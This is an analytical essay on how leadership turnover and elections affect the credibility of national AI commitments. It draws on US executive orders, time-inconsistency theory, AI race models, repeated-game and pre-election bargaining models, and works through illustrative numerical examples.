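# Leadership Turnover and the Credibility of National AI Commitments

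## National AI commitments and what a change of government does to them

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to work on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of artificial intelligence. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he succeeded Biden. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 revocations.

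Biden's order was a national AI commitment, meaning a government's public promise to its own citizens or to other states about how it will develop, limit, test, fund or use AI. Many such promises achieve little unless later governments keep them. For example, a limit on dangerous training runs does no good if it lapses before anyone has the chips to attempt one.

A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect the government to keep it even when doing so becomes difficult. For example, a commitment to test AI models before release is easy to keep when the tests delay nobody, but others start to doubt it when a test delays a domestic company's product and a foreign competitor is about to release a similar one.

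### Kinds of commitment

A government can make AI commitments to a domestic or foreign audience, and it can promise to hold AI back or to speed it up. Commitments also differ in the legal instrument used to make them.

| Commitment | Audience | Direction | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Domestic | Mostly restraint | Executive order |
| Executive Order 14179 (2025) | Domestic | Acceleration | Executive order |
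| Memorandum M-24-10 (2024), on federal agencies' own use of AI | Domestic | Restraint | Agency guidance |
| National AI Initiative Act (2020), on federal AI research | Domestic | Acceleration | Statute |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023), on the risks of advanced AI | Foreign | Restraint | Political declaration |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Foreign | Restraint | Treaty |

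The first two rows show a policy reversal. Biden's order required agencies to write new guidelines, appoint AI officers and in some cases propose regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Three days after revoking it, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. This is also a commitment that a later president could drop just as fast.

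A commitment's legal form determines whose agreement a successor needs to undo it. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs the legislature to repeal a statute. Order 14179, for example, takes its definition of AI from the 2020 statute, so the president who revoked his predecessor's order kept Congress's wording.

The audience column is approximate, because foreign governments also read domestic orders. A government trying to guess American intentions in 2025 would probably have learned more from Executive Order 14179 than from any joint declaration.

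### Two reasons a promise fails

Economists have studied broken government promises since the 1970s, mostly under the name "time inconsistency", which means that the best promise to make today may no longer be worth keeping later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams. But people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build, and the government then puts up the dams.

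Their two-period version shows exactly where the promise fails. Let $S$ be the aim that government and citizens share, $\pi_2$ the government's later policy, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ what everyone else does in the first and second periods, according to decision rules $X_1$ and $X_2$. People act in the first period partly on the policy they expect in the second, so $x_1$ depends on $\pi_2$. The best plan, fixed in advance, satisfies

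$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

The last term is the benefit the promise brings beforehand by changing how people act while they wait. By the second period, $x_1$ is already fixed, so the government leaves the last term out of its calculation and picks a different policy.

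In an AI pause between two powers, each promises to hold back so that the other will too. Once the other has stopped, the promise has achieved its purpose, and the state that made it is tempted to break it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that this temptation can grow over time. Computing power keeps increasing even during a pause that everyone respects, so a state that cheats in secret needs less time to reach the frontier where development stopped if it starts in the later years than in the early ones.

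This can happen without a change of government. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Nobel Prize's background paper on their award, stresses that the time-consistency problem does not depend on any conflict of aims between government and citizens. Such models treat the later policymaker as a separate player with the same aims as the first.

Turnover, the replacement of one head of government by another, raises a separate problem. The incumbent who made the promise maximized $S$, but the successor maximizes a different function, $S'$, and may never have thought the promise a good idea. Trump, for example, did not share Biden's view of AI regulation when he took office. Kydland and Prescott mention "a change of administration" only in passing, as a change in the objective, but they note that it immediately changes people's expectations and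 therefore their behaviour.

Keeping a leader from breaking a promise and keeping a successor from reversing it require different remedies. A leader may keep a promise if breaking it would ruin that leader's own reputation. The same threat does little to a successor whose reputation rests on having opposed the promise. A successor responds to the law, or to the cost of undoing work that others have built on, though in many systems a successor can change the law. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons why bargainers cannot commit, along with the lack of any authority above states.

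### Which changes count

Not every new leader brings new aims. When George H. W. Bush followed Ronald Reagan in 1989, the presidency stayed within one party and, broadly, one set of supporters. Political scientists distinguish turnover from coalition change, in which the new leader depends on different social groups or a different party from the predecessor. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) presents a worldwide dataset on this distinction. According to the QoG database entry for one of its variables, *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a change occurs when the groups "whose support allows a leader to retain and exercise power" differ from those that kept the predecessor in power. Coders identify the leader and the date of each transition, then the groups whose support the leader needs. The variable excludes minor shifts and new coalitions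 that last less than 30 days.

The definition covers dictatorships as well as democracies, which is useful for AI, where the two leading powers have very different political systems. But it is only a proxy for what a rival wants to know, because a successor from the other party may keep a promise that also suits the new coalition. For example, Biden's January 2025 orders on AI infrastructure and on cybersecurity both still stood when Wiley wrote, two days into Trump's term.

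The end of a commitment is just as hard to date. Formal repeal is the visible kind of ending, but even it leaves much of the earlier work in place. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, the Biden administration reported by the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the 2023 order, except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025. Revoking the order did not by itself undo that work, so the rescission order also directs two White House officials to review everything agencies did under the revoked texts. Order 14179 repeats this instruction for AI and gives the budget office 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI systems.

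Order 14179 also covers measures that officials cannot cancel quickly. Until they can, agency heads are to grant "all available exemptions" that the law allows, so a rule may remain in force but bind hardly anyone.

A government can also stop implementing a commitment without issuing any document that says so. It keeps the commitment in force but lets the office that carries it out run short of money and staff. A foreign observer who tracks only legal texts sees no change. Durability therefore has to mean how long a commitment stays in force and officials keep carrying it out, which may be much shorter than the time it remains legally in force.

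International agreements also let a new government withdraw under their rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that signatories will want a plausible path to exit, because a state's assessment of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than its views in other fields, and that an agreement that leaves too little freedom makes violation more likely. A successor who uses an exit clause ends the commitment without breaking it. That distinction may matter little to a rival that stopped its own development in exchange, although an announced exit at least gives the rival warning.

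### The state as a single player

Most formal work on AI competition leaves out changes of government. In a race model, rivals choose how fast or how safely to develop AI, and each wants to be first. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several development teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety in order to win. In the model, more enmity between the teams can increase the danger of disaster. Later work has applied race models to states. It usually treats each state as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with fixed aims, and assumes that the state cares about the outcome of the whole race, however many elections take place before it ends.

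Models have to simplify to explain anything, and some modellers say plainly what they have left out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, acknowledges that it treats nations as rational actors even though the ruling party in each nation is also trying to stay in power. Another limitation it lists may matter more here. The two states choose once between two policies, and the choice is permanent, so the model doesn't allow for a later government abandoning a moratorium.

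Other models let a state defect after the agreement has begun. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two states or blocs that cooperate or race. A state that defects improves its chance of winning but restarts the race, and both sides lose the protection against catastrophe that the agreement gave them. A simple way to write the temptation is that a state defects when

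$$\Delta p \cdot V > \Delta r \cdot L,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the gain in its chance of winning, $V$ the value of winning, $\Delta r$ the added risk of catastrophe and $L$ the loss if catastrophe comes. Good verification can hold down $\Delta p$. The other three quantities are largely judgments, and they belong to whoever governs. A successor inherits the same treaty and the same chips but may think the catastrophe far-fetched, and then an agreement that was stable in December is unstable in January, with no change in technology at all.

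Changes of government also pose a problem for signalling models. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), State A tries to convince State B that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let it override B's sovereignty. If B doubts this, B may attack first. A's later choice depends partly on its "type", roughly how restrained it really is, and models of this kind normally assume that the type stays the same from the signal to the choice. But an election in between can bring in a government of a different type, so B may read the signal correctly and still face a government that never sent it.

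A proposed AI agreement can outlast the president who signs it. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the example of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. US presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 fall within that period. Because of the two-term limit, a president who took office in January 2029 and signed the agreement would have to leave by January 2037, with three years of the pause still to run. The successor would inherit the pause while growth in computing power kept making secret cheating quicker.

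A rival deciding whether to hold back has to forecast what the next government will do as well as the present one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sees a 50 per cent chance of a change of government, a 95 per cent chance that the incumbent would keep the agreement if still in office, and a 40 per cent chance that the likely successor would keep it. The overall chance that the agreement is kept is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 67.5 per cent. Making the incumbent perfectly reliable would add only 2.5 percentage points, while raising the successor's figure to 60 per cent would add ten. With numbers like these, a quiet understanding with the opposition would do more for the agreement than a summit at which leaders persuade each other of their sincerity.

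### Do elections weaken a state's word or strengthen it?

States whose leaders stay in office longer seem better placed to make credible commitments, and this is an old idea. *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (Gaubatz 1996) opens with a passage of Thucydides in which the oligarchs who had seized power in Athens, and who had an obvious interest in making this argument, invite the Spartan king to make peace with them "instead of the inconstant commons". The paper contrasts them with Machiavelli, who thought that republics keep their agreements far better than princes do and complained that all the historians said the opposite.

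The modern version of the pessimistic view holds that when voters' preferences shift, they elect new leaders, who have no obligation to keep their predecessors' promises. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) observes that the ease of replacing leaders increases their accountability but may make it harder for democracies to offer credible long-term commitments. If that is right, an elected government's promise of AI restraint is reliable for about one term, and a rival should discount it after that.

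The optimistic view is that leaders can make more credible commitments when voters can remove them easily. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states because of audience costs, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for going back on a public threat or promise. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* instead relies on leader-specific punishment, in which other states refuse to cooperate with a leader caught cheating for as long as that leader holds office, but start afresh with the successor. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, provided that they would lose less by doing so than by going without cooperation. Because leaders know this, those whom voters can easily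 remove can credibly promise deeper cooperation than those who are hard to remove.

These views only partly conflict. The optimists explain why leaders keep their own promises, which is a remedy for time inconsistency, while the pessimists worry about what the next leader will do. They disagree about whether voters and foreign governments treat a successor who drops an inherited promise as a cheat or as someone with a mandate to drop it. The revocation of Order 14110 is an awkward case for the optimists, because Wiley describes the move as expected and previewed for months. Accountability to voters can push new leaders to break a predecessor's promise if they promised to do so.

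Nieman and Gibler (2023) argue in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* that the reliability of military alliances depends on the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege, and much less on domestic institutions. On this view, elections do little to strengthen or weaken a commitment. They point to Poland, which raised its military budget by 60 per cent after Russia's invasion of Ukraine even though Biden had pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Their argument may not carry over to AI agreements, because breaking a promise to send troops is much easier to see than cheating inside a data centre. But if they are right and it does, treating each state as a unitary actor, as the race models do, is a better approximation than it looks, and a rival should spend its effort on inspections and pay less attention to opinion polls.

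## Repeated-game models: promises between rivals when one government can be replaced

Rivals can keep promises that no court enforces if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats this year loses its partner's cooperation in later years. Game theorists study this with repeated games. The argument holds only if the state that decides today is, in effect, the same player that would suffer next year, and AI race models usually assume this.

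### Where race models hold the player fixed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, chance gives each of $n$ teams a capability between 0 and $\mu$, and the team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team counts its own success as worth 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses

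$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{\mu}{en}\right).$$

With two teams and $\mu=1$, both take full precautions when enmity is 0.5. When enmity is 1, both choose a safety level of $s=0.5$, and the chance of disaster is one half. Elections that bring in more hostile governments could in principle have an effect of this size, but the model cannot represent them because every team keeps the same enmity $e$ and chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest some refinements, such as giving teams different levels of enmity, but none in which a team's aims change.

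Later models let rivals respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to an all-out race, and they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is slower than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If disaster arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$ whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the two firms can keep to the pace of safety only if

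$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

As long as $\lambda$ is also below $(1-g)\alpha$, a joint slowdown can be sustained by a "grim trigger", in which both go slowly until one breaks away and then both race forever. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. A government that put the danger at 0.9 could keep to the slowdown, while one that put it at 0.4 would do better to break away. But the model's firms last forever and never revise their view of the danger.

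| Model | Players | Aims | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Several development teams | One level of enmity, the same for every team | One choice of safety level |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Two states | Fixed value of winning and fixed cost of losing control | One choice, to race or to pause |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Two countries | Fixed national payoffs | The decisions at one review date |
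| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Constant growth, rivalry and discount rates | Infinite, unless disaster strikes |

No published AI race model appears to include an election. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a game in which a dice roll decides a US election every two turns, but the game is an exercise for human players and has no equilibrium to solve for.

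The "crazy type" in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), borrowed from older work on predatory pricing, is probably the closest thing in a formal model to a hostile successor. A crazy firm never stops, whatever its rival does, and each firm knows only the probability $p$ that its rival is rational. In an example with the values behind the paper's figures, where a firm takes two units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if $p$ is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 per cent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because disaster is very likely in the example.

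As in signalling models, a player's type never changes here. A firm that stops can also never start again, so rivals who learn that it has stopped know the stop is permanent. A state's pause, however, can end at the next election.

### Adding a change of government

The effect of turnover is easiest to see in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each year, two states choose whether to race or hold back. A state gets $T$ if it races alone, $R$ if both hold back, $P$ if both race and $S$ if it holds back alone, with $T>R>P>S$. It values a payoff next year at $\delta$ times the same payoff this year, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1.

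Suppose both states hold back until one of them races, and both race forever after that. Holding back is worth $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. Cheating is worth $T+\delta P/(1-\delta)$, one good year followed by an endless race. Restraint lasts if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

Now let one of the states hold elections. Each year, with probability $q$, a government that always races replaces the one that was holding back, and the other state sees the change in time to race as well. If $V$ is the value of restraint while it lasts, then

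$$V=R+\delta\left[(1-q)V+q\,\frac{P}{1-\delta}\right].$$

Subtracting $P/(1-\delta)$, which is what a state gets by racing from the start, leaves

$$V-\frac{P}{1-\delta}=\frac{R-P}{1-\delta(1-q)}.$$

Cheating beats racing from the start by $T-P$, because it brings one year of $T$ in place of $P$. So restraint lasts only if

$$\delta(1-q)\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

A risk of turnover therefore has the same effect as impatience, and it affects both governments equally. An elected government that cares about its country's later payoffs faces the same condition as its rival, because the arrangement ends for both at the same time.

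Suppose $R=3$, $P=1$ and $\delta=0.9$, with an even chance every four years that a racing government takes over. Then $(1-q)^4=0.5$, which gives $q\approx0.159$ and $\delta(1-q)\approx0.757$. If $T=5$, the threshold is 0.5, so restraint holds even with turnover. If $T=12$, the threshold is 9/11, or about 0.818. Restraint then holds without turnover, since 0.9 is above the threshold, but fails with turnover, since 0.757 is below it.

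The prospect of continued restraint is worth 20 more than an endless race when governments never change, but only 8.2 more when they do. Turnover lowers the largest $T$ at which the agreement holds from 21 to about 9.2. These payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for AI, but the example shows that turnover matters most where the temptation to race alone is large.

The probability $q$ is the chance of a new government that would race, which is lower than the chance of a new government of any kind. With $T=12$, restraint survives if the chance of a racing successor is below about 32 per cent in each four-year period. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a change of government, and the likely successor would race with probability 0.6, the chance of a racing successor is 30 per cent and the agreement just holds. The calculation treats $q$ as given, but in some bargaining models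 the agreement itself affects the election result.

Real elections come on known dates, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose the even chance of replacement falls entirely on one election every four years. Restraint is then worth 10.2 more than racing at the start of a term, but only 6.6 more in the last year before the vote. With $T=9$, the temptation $T-P$ is 8, so each side would do better to cheat in that last year. This is true even though the smoothed condition, which spreads the risk evenly across years, narrowly holds, at 0.757 against a threshold of 0.75. Both sides can work this out in advance, so each has a reason to race a year earlier, and then a year before that, and the agreement never starts.

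### Late detection and governments that change back

So far $S$, the payoff from holding back alone, has played no part, because the other state always saw the switch in time. Suppose it learns a year late. In the year of the change it holds back while its partner races, and the condition becomes

$$\delta(1-q)\ge\frac{T-R+\frac{q}{1-q}(P-S)}{T-P}.$$

With $T=5$ and $S=0$, the threshold rises only from 0.5 to 0.547, and restraint survives. But if a year of unreturned restraint is much more damaging, say $S=-5$, the threshold is 0.784 and the agreement fails even though the temptation to cheat is modest. A state that would otherwise hold back then races because it might not find out about the next government soon enough, not because it wants to exploit its partner.

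A racing government can also lose office. Suppose a government willing to hold back returns with the same probability of 0.159 a year, and the two states then resume their agreement. With $T=12$, restraint is now worth 12.6 more than an endless race. This exceeds the temptation of 11, so the agreement that failed before now holds. A rival might reasonably tolerate a hostile administration if it expects a friendlier one to follow.

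This result, however, assumes that if the rival cheats, every later government of the elected state will refuse to cooperate with it. If each new government willing to hold back instead offers the rival a fresh start, a rival that cheats loses only the present government's cooperation, and the condition returns to $\delta(1-q)\ge(T-R)/(T-P)$. The prospect of a later return to restraint, however likely, then gives the rival no more reason to comply today. Turnover therefore weakens an agreement both when new governments race and when they forgive past cheating.

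### Punishing the leader instead of the country

McGillivray and Smith (2000) argue in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* that forgiveness can also strengthen an agreement, if it comes when the *cheating* state changes its leader. They start from the fact that American presidents often say they have no quarrel with a country's people, only with its leader, and ask what would follow if states acted on this.

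Their game adds a second step to the same prisoner's dilemma. The two leaders choose whether to cooperate, and then the citizens of each country see the result and decide whether to keep or replace their leader. Replacing a leader lowers the citizens' payoff by $K$. Leaders get the same payoffs as their citizens plus a benefit $\Psi$ for every period in office. Each leader cooperates unless one of the two *current* leaders has cheated before. Citizens replace their own leader if that leader has cheated.

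If citizens keep a cheat, they get $T$ once and then $P$ in every later period, because no foreign leader will trust theirs again. If they replace the cheat, they pay $K$ but get $R$ in every later period. They therefore replace the leader when

$$K\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(R-P).$$

Leaders know this. A leader who cheats gains $T-R$ now but gives up $\Psi$ in every later period, so cheating does not pay if

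$$\delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-R+\Psi}.$$

This condition is easier to satisfy than the ordinary one whenever $\Psi$ is larger than $R-P$, meaning that leaders care more about keeping their jobs than about the difference between cooperation and mutual racing. McGillivray and Smith think this is usually true of politicians. In the worked example with $T=12$, citizens would give up a payoff of as much as 18 to remove a leader who cheated, and a $\Psi$ of 10 would cut the required $\delta$ from 0.818 to 0.474.

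The theory also explains why voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise that they wanted broken. They may welcome the gain from cheating, but once they have it, they can restore cooperation with the foreign partner by replacing the leader. Most earlier accounts of audience costs assumed that voters would punish such a leader without explaining why. Leader-specific punishment is also more credible than permanent retaliation, which both countries would want to call off once it had begun.

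McGillivray and Smith give Jordan as an example. The Gulf states cut economic ties with it after the Gulf War because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered the new king money and trade, although he changed little of substance. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in trade data. A Hoover Institution essay that draws on the joint work adds that citizens have more reason to remove a leader if they know the punishment will end when the leader goes.

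McGillivray and Smith's model answers the pessimists by assuming that everyone in a country wants the same outcome from the game, so any new leader resumes cooperation. That assumption fits cases where the previous leader cheated for a quick gain, but it fits poorly when a successor won office after campaigning against the agreement. If voters still valued the agreement, they could remove this successor at the next election, and candidates who foresaw this would hesitate to promise to race. But voters who had come to see the agreement as a mistake would have no reason to punish anyone for abandoning it.

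Term limits cause a different problem. A president in the last year of a final term has no future in office to lose. If this president cheats, the country gains $T$, and the foreign partner then resumes cooperation with the successor. McGillivray and Smith write that leader-specific punishment never does worse than the ordinary kind, but the leaders in their model can always stay on if citizens want them. Permanent retaliation may still deter a departing president who cares about the country's future, while leader-specific punishment does not deter cheating in the final year.

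### Testing the premises against an AI race

The theory applies only when citizens on both sides can easily remove their leaders. McGillivray and Smith show that if either leader is secure, the condition for cooperation goes back to $\delta\ge(T-R)/(T-P)$. Chinese citizens cannot easily remove their leader, so cooperation between the United States and China is no easier to sustain than in the usual models, and American elections still bring the risk of a successor who races. The theory would better suit a pact among democracies, such as one between the United States and South Korea on testing.

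Citizens and foreign governments also have to catch the cheat while the cheat is still in office. This is harder in AI than in trade, because a company can run a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag $L$ between building a capability and revealing it. A firm that breaks away then has a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival can react, so a slow pace lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the earlier values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$ and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that sustains the slow pace is about 0.61 units of time if the danger $\lambda$ is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. A successor who took the danger a third less seriously would therefore keep to the slow pace only if inspectors reported about seven times as fast.

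Faster detection does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that it can tempt a firm to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In their example, with $p$ at about 8 per cent, speeding up detection initially eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop together. Detection must then become about four times faster still before either firm is willing to stop first.

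*Agreements Have a Clock* gives an illustrative timetable for a pause between two countries. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of growing computing power, it would need only 5.7 months. Cooperation requires a response window of at least 6.9 months, so it can no longer be sustained after 18.9 months, less than half a presidential term. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start.

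Elections could shorten that window further. An American handover, from the vote in early November to the inauguration on 20 January, takes about eleven weeks, or more than a third of the critical 6.9 months. If outgoing officials are reluctant to act and their replacements have not yet taken office, a rival could cheat in those weeks with less fear of a prompt response. This would be a problem even if both candidates fully supported the agreement.

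Every repeated prisoner's dilemma, including McGillivray and Smith's, assumes that next year's game is the same as this year's. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that weapons accumulate, so an ordinary repeated game is a poor model of an arms race. In his own model, an attacker wins if it has $m$ times as many arms as the defender. Evenly matched states that value conquest enough to be dangerous keep building until one extra unit would no longer be enough to win, which happens when each has the first whole number of units above $1/(m-1)$. Each state therefore builds one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, but 11 if a 10 per cent advantage is enough. By analogy, if a small lead in AI were decisive, two states would find it hard to stop early, whoever governed them.

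How long an AI lead lasts is uncertain. In the calibration behind *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, which suggests that a state could recover much of what it lost. But that figure follows from the model's assumed targets, and nobody has measured it directly.

The repeated game shows how much depends on this. Suppose that one year of racing alone gives a state an extra $x$ in every later year, even after its rival starts racing too. Without turnover, restraint then lasts only if

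$$R-P\ge(1-\delta)(T-P)+\delta x.$$

With $T=5$ and $x=1$, the agreement still holds when governments never change, because restraint is worth 20 against a temptation of 13. With the even chance of a racing successor, restraint is worth only 8.2, and the agreement fails. So a lasting lead makes even the mild temptation of the first example too strong for the agreement to hold when elections can change the government. If $x$ is greater than $R-P$, the agreement fails however patient the governments are, with or without elections.

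Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, reach a similar result for war. If the winner of a conflict can sometimes permanently eliminate the loser, patient states no longer keep a disarmed peace and fight at the first chance. If the loser can recover, peace and war alternate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race where nearly all the gain goes to the winner. In that model, verification slows development at first but brings instability in the final "breakout" stage.

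A lasting lead also weakens voters' motive to remove a leader who cheated. Suppose the injured state will resume cooperation only if the new leader gives up what the old one gained, perhaps by deleting a model or shutting down a data centre. Voters then compare $R$ with $P+x$, and the largest loss they would accept to replace the leader falls to $\delta(R-P-x)/(1-\delta)$. In the example with $x=1$, that is 9 instead of 18. If $x$ is above 2, they would rather keep the leader who cheated than give up the lead.

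## Bargaining models: agreements negotiated before an election

An agreement can change the chance of a hostile successor, which repeated-game models usually treat as fixed. Voters judge the government that signed the agreement, and negotiators know this when they settle the terms. The successor also starts bargaining from those terms. After a Conservative government took Britain into the European Economic Community in 1973, Labour promised to renegotiate, won office in 1974 and obtained concessions in return for staying in.

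### Bargaining before and after the vote

*Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018) uses the British case to introduce a model of this sequence. A foreign government wants the home country to carry out a project worth $V$ to the foreign government, $v_f$ to the friendlier of two home parties and $v_h$ to the more hostile one, with $V>v_f>v_h$. Neither home party would carry it out on the original terms, so the foreign government has to offer something. Events then run as follows.

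1. The foreign government offers a transfer $b$, and the home government accepts or refuses.
2. The home country holds an election.
3. Something unforeseen, such as a recession, raises or lowers the project's value to everyone at home by $\lambda$.
4. The winner inherits the agreed transfer, or the original terms if nobody signed. One side may propose a new transfer. If the other refuses, the old one stands, and the winner either continues or quits.

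In the last step, the election winner can get more only by credibly threatening to quit, and the threat is credible only if the project's value to the winner plus the inherited transfer is negative. If the project still benefits the two governments jointly, the foreign government pays more to keep it. Otherwise, the project ends. The inherited transfer therefore affects how much the winner is paid, but not whether the project continues.

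Suppose first that the deal has no influence on the vote. The two governments then sign whenever the incumbent's value $v$ satisfies $v+V\ge 0$, however likely a hostile successor is. Let $\delta$ be the weight they put on the period after the election, which is larger the closer the election is. The total gain from signing now is

$$(1-\delta)(v+V),$$

because the two sides expect the same total value after the election whether or not they sign before it. The successor's identity cancels out. In the repeated game, by contrast, turnover worked like impatience. Here the foreign government pays for the project period by period, so neither side relies on the successor to make today's bargain worthwhile.

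The result changes once voters respond to the deal. A voter who values the project at $v$ prefers the hostile party if

$$v\le\frac{v_f+v_h}{2}+(V-b).$$

The term $V-b$ is what the home country could still extract from the foreign government. When it is large, even voters who like the project want a tough negotiator, but when the terms are already generous, these voters prefer a party that will keep the deal. A generous deal therefore helps the friendly party and hurts the hostile one, even if the hostile party negotiated it.

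A friendly incumbent and the foreign government both want the incumbent to win, and this matters more as the vote approaches. Close to an election, they may therefore sign even a deal whose immediate costs exceed its benefits, and the foreign government may pay more than it needs to. A hostile incumbent hurts its chances of re-election by signing, so it signs only if the project's immediate benefits exceed its costs and the election is far enough away. The more it values office, the further away the election must be. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that this may help explain why Syriza, the Greek party that came to power opposing the country's bailout, stayed the largest party in parliament after failing to win better terms.

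Similar outcomes can arise even if voters do not look ahead. In their *Supplemental Appendix* (2018), Buisseret and Bernhardt consider voters who simply reward an incumbent for good terms. If the deal matters enough to these voters and the parties are far enough apart, a hostile incumbent still gets either no deal or the least it would accept. The reluctance now comes from the foreign government, which does not want to help re-elect the incumbent.

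### Does a hostile opposition win better terms?

An older idea, the Schelling conjecture, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, holds that opposition at home strengthens a negotiator. If a hostile legislature must ratify the deal, the foreign side has to offer enough to satisfy it. An opposition party that can only win office later can have the opposite effect. If becoming more extreme makes the party less likely to win, the foreign government has less need to help the friendly incumbent with a generous offer, or to protect the agreement against a hostile successor, so it offers less.

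This reversal occurs only if the hostile party is already far from the typical voter and the offer strongly affects the election result. If the hostile party is competitive, a more hostile opposition still brings better terms, as Schelling's argument implies.

Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, also find that the conjecture depends on how voters judge their leaders. In their model, a hawkish incumbent facing forward-looking voters may turn down a good deal before the election, because settling the matter would remove the voters' reason to keep a hawk. Unlike Buisseret and Bernhardt, they find that the foreign power prefers to wait when an election is imminent, since an early deal gives up the chance to press a dovish winner for more.

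There is some evidence for each view. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite Rickard and Caraway's finding that the International Monetary Fund attached milder labour-market conditions to loans negotiated within six months of an election. *Negotiating under political uncertainty*, by contrast, opens with the Irish presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers postponing talks on car emissions until after the 2013 German election. Waiting is probably less attractive in an AI race, where a few months' delay could do more harm than in a negotiation about cars.

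### A compute cap as an illustration

In a hypothetical agreement, an elected government caps the computing power used in its country's largest AI training runs, and a foreign power pays for the cap in money or access to chips. Nobody has proposed these terms, and all the numbers are invented. Each year the cap is worth 10 to the foreign power, −4 to the friendly party and −8 to the hostile party. Holding office is worth 5 a year, and the winner of the election serves a four-year term. Either side is equally likely to make the offer in a renegotiation, unforeseen events shift the cap's value by up to 10 in either direction, and the median voter values the cap at anything between −20 and 20.

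If the cap has no effect on the vote, either party signs it, because 10 is more than 4 or 8. If voters do respond, Buisseret and Bernhardt's formulas give these results:

| Time until the election | Friendly government | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Signs for 3.3 a year | Signs for 7.4 a year |
| One year | Signs for 2.6 a year | No deal |

Without a deal, the hostile party has a 60 per cent chance of winning the election. Signing for 7.4 a year cuts that chance to 41 per cent, which the party accepts if it can collect the payment for three years before the election. With only one year left, it would want more than the foreign power is willing to pay. The cut-off is just under two years before the election. If office were worth 10 a year, the cut-off would be longer than a full term, and a hostile government would never sign.

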